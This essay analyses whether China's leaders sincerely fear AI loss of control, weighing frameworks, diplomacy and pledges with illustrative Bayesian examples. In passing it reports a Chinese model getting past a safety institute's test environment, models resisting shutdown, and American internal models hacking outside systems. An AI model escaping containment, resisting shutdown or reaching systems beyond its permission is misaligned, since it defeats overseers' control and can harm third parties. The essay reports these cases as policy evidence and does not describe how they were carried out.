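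Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese leaders put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent if both countries race, 8 percent if only China slows down, and 3 percent if both do. They also fear falling permanently behind, and would accept up to 5 percentage points of extra risk to avoid it. If they think there is only a 20 percent chance that America would keep an agreement to slow down, joining it lowers the expected risk from 10 percent to 7. That reduction is less than 5 points, so they refuse. If they think the chance is 80 percent, the expected risk falls to 4 percent, a reduction of 6 points, and they accept.

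The leaders are equally afraid of AI in both cases, but their decision changes with how far they trust the other side. Analysts who spoke to CBS News for *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* see distrust as the main obstacle. Better ways of checking compliance, or terms that don't require China to stay behind, could therefore matter more than further warnings about the danger.

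A government that doesn't believe in the danger at all sees no benefit in slowing down, so it would refuse however much it trusted America. Anyone who sees only the refusal can't distinguish this government from the frightened one that doubts American promises. If the frightened government would refuse such a proposal 95 percent of the time and the indifferent one 99 percent, an observer who starts at even odds should, after a refusal, put the chance that the government is frightened at about 49 percent. Acceptance would have been much more informative, because almost no indifferent government would accept.

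A leader could accept the whole *Qiushi* scenario and still want to go faster for now if they doubted that Chinese AI was advanced enough to be dangerous yet. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether it was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies were debating. According to Thorbecke, he said Chinese developers might "need to speed up their pace" before they could feel the risks too. Beijing also has an economic reason to keep going, since its latest Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI one of its main development strategies.

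Another reason, according to Lian Jye Su of Omdia, is that China's centralized authority may make it better able than America to respond to an AI disaster. Leaders who believe this might worry about loss of control but still expect to survive it. But Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment cautioned in the same article that neither government appears ready for a real loss-of-control incident.

Precautions that China can take without an American partner are a better test of its leaders' fear. China could require its own developers to prove that their models accept shutdown, and it would give up little in a race by doing so, since an uncontrollable model is not much of an asset. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies took a small step in this direction by issuing guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Officials also had a Chinese case to respond to in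 August, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a test environment of Britain's AI Security Institute. Thorbecke credits the finding to the US-based Frontier Security, but neither Thorbecke nor The Straits Times mentions any response from Chinese officials.

That silence is a little more informative than the rejection of Amodei's proposal, because responding wouldn't have required China to trust anyone or fall behind. It is still weak evidence, since regulators may have contacted Moonshot privately, and TC260 may have had Kimi K3 in mind when it wrote framework 3.0.

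### A channel, then guardrails

Less than two weeks after Beijing's refusal, Xi met Trump in Washington. On 26 September the two countries agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI, with the next session planned for November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Thorbecke reports that the summit also produced a channel for reporting AI-related incidents, and that Xi told Trump "AI must be kept under human control".

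Xi had used almost the same words in Shanghai. A leader who repeats a phrase to the head of a rival state probably regards it as settled policy, so the July sentence is harder to dismiss as conference rhetoric. But Trump had called fears of AI extinction a "hoax" that same month, so Xi could take the more responsible position without giving anything up.

Thorbecke sees two problems with the channel. The first is that officials may not answer in a crisis. Beijing declined the Pentagon's call on a crisis line in 2023, during the crisis over a Chinese spy balloon. The second is that a channel for reporting incidents only helps after something has gone wrong, so it wouldn't have made Moonshot or OpenAI test their models more carefully.

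Setting up the channel required little of China. Using it honestly would be harder, because a Chinese official who reported an escaped Chinese model would be admitting a failure to China's main rival and perhaps revealing what the model could do. The agreement is weak evidence that China would cooperate on frontier risk, since governments have little reason to plan for incidents they consider impossible. However, "AI-related incidents" could also cover military accidents or ordinary hacking.

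The two leaders met again on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries in Shenzhen. The next day Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

Trump's remark is surprising mainly because he had gone from talking about a "hoax" to talking about guardrails in about two months. It would be stronger evidence about China if Beijing had described the guardrails in its own record. Governments word such records carefully, and Beijing could have included a limit if it wanted credit for accepting one. The brief record suggests either that the two sides hadn't agreed on details or that Beijing didn't want to commit itself in public.

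The point about military decisions is more specific, and it fits what Chinese diplomats say elsewhere. In September, Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the United Nations, urged governments to approach military AI cautiously to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race. But keeping humans involved in military decisions limits how armies use AI without limiting how capable a company may make its next model. Generals usually want to make such decisions themselves, and neither country can easily check whether the other's generals are making them.

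The autumn's diplomacy makes it somewhat more likely that China would accept some shared limits, but gives almost no evidence about whether it would accept limits on frontier development. If a Chinese official ever used the incident channel to tell Washington that a Chinese model had escaped, that could be better evidence than any of the speeches.

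## Why do hawks and cooperation advocates give the same words different weight?

Hawks and cooperation advocates usually agree on what TC260 wrote, what the companies signed and what Xi said. They disagree about how likely China was to make the same statements without meaning them, and about how sure anyone needs to be that China is sincere before acting on them.

### One sentence, two readers

Two careful people can end up far apart after reading the same sentence. In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, both read the sentence on self-replication in framework 1.0. Both start with a 30 percent chance that China's leaders are seriously worried about frontier risk, and both think there is a 90 percent chance that worried leaders would allow such a sentence.

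The two readers disagree only about how likely unworried leaders would be to allow the sentence. The first reader puts the probability at 0.6 because they think standards bodies list every risk their members can name. The second puts it at 0.2 because they think a committee supervised by the censorship office wouldn't write about AI seizing control from humans unless its superiors took the idea seriously.

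Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the rest:

- First reader: (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69, or 39 percent.
- Second reader: (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41, or 66 percent.

Neither hawks nor cooperation advocates have made a mistake. They disagree about how Chinese committees work, so more argument about whether AI can copy itself wouldn't bring them closer. It would help to know how often these committees delete risks that their superiors find silly. In the one known case, TC260 dropped "long-term risks" when it turned its 2024 guidance into a draft standard. That suggests passages about such risks survive more easily in non-binding documents, which favours the hawks' reading.

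TC260 has published three editions of the framework, but they share drafters and wording, so the second and third are not independent evidence. The weight of a repeated entry depends on how likely TC260 was to keep an entry it already had. If that probability is 0.95 under worried leaders and 0.9 under unworried ones, the two later editions raise the first reader's estimate only from 39 to 42 percent. Applying the first edition's probabilities to all three would raise it to 59 percent. New material, such as the reports of shutdown resistance in framework 3.0, needs its own estimate.

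Now suppose the government delays the release of a leading Chinese model because the developer can't show that the model doesn't resist shutdown. Both readers put the probability of such a delay at 0.3 if leaders are worried and 0.03 if they aren't. The delay is unlikely in either case, but because it is ten times as likely if leaders are worried, it alone raises a reader's probability that they are worried from 30 to 81 percent.

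| What the readers have seen | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 30% |
| The sentence in framework 1.0 | 39% | 66% |
| Three editions, wrongly counted as independent | 59% | 98% |
| A delayed release alone | 81% | 81% |
| The sentence and a delayed release | 87% | 95% |
| The sentence and no delayed release | 32% | 58% |

An act that required a sacrifice would nearly end the disagreement, leaving the readers less than 10 points apart. The last row assumes that outsiders would hear about a delay. If so, hearing of none moves the first reader almost back to their starting estimate.

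### Experts, drafts and promises

The second reader's low figure depends partly on leaders paying attention to experts. When China Media Project asked Matt Sheehan what China's leaders understand about AI, he said "we don't really know". He suggested looking at whom they listen to, and named Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and says openly that AI safety needs action. Xi once wrote to Yao to congratulate him on 20 years of work in China. The letter shows that Yao has standing with China's top leaders, but not that they take his advice.

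According to the Carnegie Endowment, prominent Chinese figures made AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China, though one that ranked below growth, by attending the 2023 Bletchley summit and signing a global statement on extinction risk. Advocates of cooperation can take this as a reason for more meetings. Hawks can reply that if AI safety needed foreign prestige to be taken seriously, China may abandon it when it conflicts with economic targets.

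Advocates sometimes skip these steps. According to the summary of Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast with two members of Concordia AI, the Chinese government and AI community are "well-aware" of the risks, and international coordination is "therefore quite possible". Coordination does require awareness of the risks, but awareness alone doesn't make it likely.

The camps also use different track records to predict whether non-binding texts will become rules. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, looks at China's domestic regulation. Over four years, China built mandatory registration and testing of models, then added labelling, strict rules for companion chatbots and emerging safeguards for agents. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, look instead at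 trade agreements, where they say China takes the benefits and uses state power to avoid the obligations.

Both histories could be right, because the first is about a government binding its companies and the second is about a government binding itself. A Chinese rule requiring developers to test whether models accept shutdown would bind companies, so a hawk could expect such a rule and still reject a treaty. Advocates have the harder task of explaining why they expect the next rule to cover loss of control when no binding rule has done so yet.

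Hawks and cooperation advocates disagree about whether vague company pledges are a first step toward action or a substitute for it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that China's leading AI developers generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. If so, a pledge that no regulator enforces will change little, which supports the hawks. But companies with that attitude should respond quickly once a regulator does demand something, so the pledge could still matter as a draft of what the regulator later requires. CAICT's July 2025 revision of the AIIA commitments is some evidence against the first-step reading, because it added no thresholds.

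#### A promise from a rival

Dodge and Hochberg give almost no weight to a rival's promises. They argue that China favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". In their view, treaties would bind American companies through the courts, while the Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored them. They also argue that China is behind, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up. They consider verification almost impossible because the same model can draft both legal briefs and phishing campaigns, and inspectors would have nothing to count.

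The point about verification is strong. Leicht and Singer (2026), who are much friendlier to pacing, also describe the science of verification as nascent in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* The argument about motive is weaker, because it lets almost any Chinese behaviour confirm the theory. Hawks can treat Chinese support for limits as evidence of a plan to cheat, and a refusal as evidence that China won't slow down. Two months after Dodge and Hochberg wrote that China had a strong preference for AI arms control, Beijing dismissed Amodei's proposal. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that China refused because his terms would have kept it behind, but then the supposed preference for arms control explains little.

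Sheehan wants talks that would work even if the hawks are right about trust. Americans can't rely on Chinese officials' claims to take a risk "very seriously", but a long technical conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought about the risk and worked on guardrails. An official who can explain how a Chinese laboratory tests for evasion of human control is giving evidence of understanding that is hard to fake, though it isn't evidence of intent.

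### What happened with climate change

Kyle Chan's comparison with climate policy gives the advocates a case in which China eventually acted on a danger that foreigners had been warning about. According to Chan, China helped found the UN's climate science panel in 1988 and officially took the problem seriously from the start, but resisted binding commitments for years. Peak electricity demand often exceeded supply by 10 to 20 percent, and some commentators called climate policy a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold China back.

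Chan places the turning point in the mid-2000s, when twelve government agencies spent four years studying how climate change would affect China. Their 2006 report found that climate change was already threatening the country's ecosystems and food security. In 2011 China made clean technology a core part of its Five-Year Plan, and the conspiracy talk stopped, possibly in part because of censorship. This is why Chan wants AI safety to become a domestic priority in China too.

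The parallel with AI is close in places. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China. The Straits Times reports that warnings of AI doomsday feel remote and distinctly Western to many people in China. Leicht and Singer think Beijing's position may change as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Such evidence would be AI's equivalent of the 2006 report.

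Hawks can use the same history. In 2007, a year after the report, President Hu Jintao was still saying that rich countries should cut emissions first and that poorer ones should put development first. The government was concerned about climate change and still refused to accept limits. China's later action also created a huge export industry in solar panels, batteries and electric cars, whereas delaying an AI model creates no similar industry. Droughts and floods built up over decades, while a government might get only one warning from an AI system that escapes. So although the climate case is good evidence that Chinese leaders can change their minds, it is weak evidence that they would do so in time on AI.

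### "We can't slow down because China won't"

Thompson interviewed a dozen experts on China and AI because he kept hearing the same argument:

1. America must slow down before it builds AI that escapes human control.
2. America can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't slow down.
4. Therefore America can't slow down.

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's short version of the hawks' argument, given on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If it is certain that China won't pause, nothing TC260 writes can change what America should do.

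In his reply in Thompson's interviews, Sheehan mostly disputes the second step. He accepts that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. But he doubts that the winner would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead so large that it could disable the other side's cyber and nuclear forces and dominate it permanently. He says nuclear security specialists find this kind of advantage hard to believe. If Sheehan is right, falling behind for a while would be bad but recoverable, so America could risk testing whether China means what it says.

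Martin Chorzempa's view is awkward for both camps. He thinks Chinese companies are more committed to artificial general intelligence and self-improving AI than most people believe. DeepSeek and Moonshot name general intelligence as their goal, and other companies discuss recursive self-improvement in calls with investors. That supports the third step. But he also believes these companies are leaving the hard safety problems to American labs. If so, publishing American safety research could reduce the danger from Chinese models without any Chinese promise. The Center for American Progress recommends publishing alignment and control techniques even if China publishes nothing in return.

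Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson also cites, gives a reason why sincere concern might not produce urgency. Chinese researchers tend to expect general intelligence to arrive slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to expect a sudden, rapid advance in software. Someone with the Chinese view can worry about loss of control and still think there is plenty of time to deal with it.

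Other critics reject the argument outright. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race*, Alvin Wang Graylin calls the claim that China would race on to victory if America slowed "complete BS". American policy also depends less on the third step than Bessent suggested, because Trump doesn't want to slow down in the first place and so isn't waiting for Chinese reassurance. Before meeting Xi in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Lee. After the meeting, he said he still meant to outpace China.

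#### How sure is sure enough?

The two camps often seem to disagree about China because they are answering different questions. A hawk can accept that Chinese leaders are worried but deny that their worry would lead to restraint or a verifiable agreement. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, accepts that a growing number of researchers in China's laboratories and policy community are concerned about AI safety, but finds that their concern hasn't led to safety practices comparable to American ones. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts, but it also wants America to have a lead of 12 to 24 months and thinks talks are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead.

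The Center for American Progress asks much less of China, arguing that serious talks require only that both governments understand how bad losing control of AI would be. An AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Party's rule, so Beijing has a selfish reason to ask how American companies prevent accidents. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether framework 3.0 shows goodwill.

Suppose, again for illustration, that trusting China wrongly would hurt America nine times as much as trusting it rightly would help. Then America should act only if it is more than 90 percent sure that China is sincere. If the loss and the gain are equal, 50 percent is enough. If the loss is only a tenth of the gain, as it might be for a few days of meetings, about 9 percent is enough. The first reader, at 39 percent, should therefore support talks, and the second, at 66 percent, should still reject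 a treaty that would be ruinous if China cheated. In much of the public debate, one side is defending talks while the other is attacking treaties.

Verification could bring hawks and cooperation advocates closer by reducing the harm from misjudging China's commitments. Two proposals do not depend on how worried Chinese leaders are. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, since restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently second, and says America must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual one.

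### Who gains from each reading?

Each camp accuses the other of seeing what it wants to see. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes the case against the hawks. In 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded the warning was just a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill on safety testing used a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to warn that the bill would let China take the lead.

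These examples are a good reason to check such claims, but a company can profit from a true warning. Transformer accepts that some people giving these warnings sincerely believe them. The companies' interests also conflict. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls the controls misguided, and both say their policy would help America win.

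Critics accuse cooperation advocates of wanting a Chinese partner so badly that they find one in any official text. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* dismissed an earlier Chinese AI guideline as "a PR statement" of the kind Beijing publishes after any international event. It said the optimists didn't understand China, and that nobody there was discussing the guideline while people were complaining that Baidu's language model was worse than ChatGPT.

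That was a fair test at the time, and China would do better on it now. According to Thorbecke, the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Some of the best-known optimists have also published bad news, as Singer did about the unkept Seoul promises, which suggests they aren't simply believing what they want to. But the writer's main complaint still applies to anyone who treats a new edition of a framework as a change of policy. Thompson makes a similar complaint about the other side, saying that people in the AI industry kept telling him they weren't China experts and then defended America's AI strategy with claims about China.

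An organization's funding is a poor guide to which camp it belongs to. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, funded CSET and RAND, research organizations that Transformer links to the push to restrict China's access to chips. The same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder. A donor's worry about AI catastrophe can evidently lead to either a hawkish or a cooperative view of China.

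### The same standard for American companies

Dodge and Hochberg give a principled reason to trust American commitments more than Chinese ones: American courts enforce the law against the powerful. This reason applies to treaties and statutes, but not to voluntary pledges such as the Seoul commitments, which no court enforces in either country. Hawks who dismiss the AIIA commitments as unenforceable should therefore also give little weight to American pledges, especially since the leading American companies have weakened theirs.

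Anthropic judges Chinese laboratories by what they do, not by how worried their researchers are, a test that is uncomfortable when applied to Anthropic itself. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed coordinated pacing, but neither began a formal pause, as the Center for American Progress points out. Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in first place might want a slowdown whether or not it was afraid, so Amodei's essay is weak evidence of concern, much as the first reader thought the self-replication sentence was.

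American companies look better when judged by what they have given up for safety. After incidents in July 2026 in which their internal models hacked outside systems, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training of new models until they had strengthened their safeguards. In April, Anthropic had released its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. That is close to the delayed release in the worked example, and no Chinese company is known to have done the same. When companies from both countries are held to the same standard, the leading American ones still come out ahead, but because of these acts rather than their pledges.

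Hawks also tend to compare American companies with the Chinese government, but comparing the two governments gives a quite different picture. Xi says that AI must always remain under human control, while Trump called efforts to constrain it a "sick conspiracy". Yet the Trump administration set up what the Center for American Progress describes as a secret, de facto licensing system for frontier models, and it used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks. Officials may have been thinking more about cyberattacks than about loss of control, but a Chinese analyst who read only Trump's words would have badly underestimated how far his government would go to restrict AI. Hawks who ignore China's reassuring statements should therefore be equally careful with its dismissive ones, including the one about "fearmongering".

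Cooperation advocates also apply a double standard. Transformer examines who profits from American warnings about China, but treats the absence of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from China's "AI+" plan as a fair guide to Beijing's priorities. Governments leave things out of published plans for many reasons. Transformer's better evidence is that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which a state-led push for AGI would need.

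Beijing applies the hawks' standard to America. In a post before the September talks, CCTV demanded that the United States first investigate its own companies and subject them to third-party audits. The Center for American Progress replies that much of this is already happening: state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. China would struggle to meet the same demand, since CAICT hides the names of most models that do badly in its tests.

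The distrust is also mutual among engineers. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone. Liu expects AI to take over his speciality within a year but keeps working because other companies' models would advance even if he stopped.
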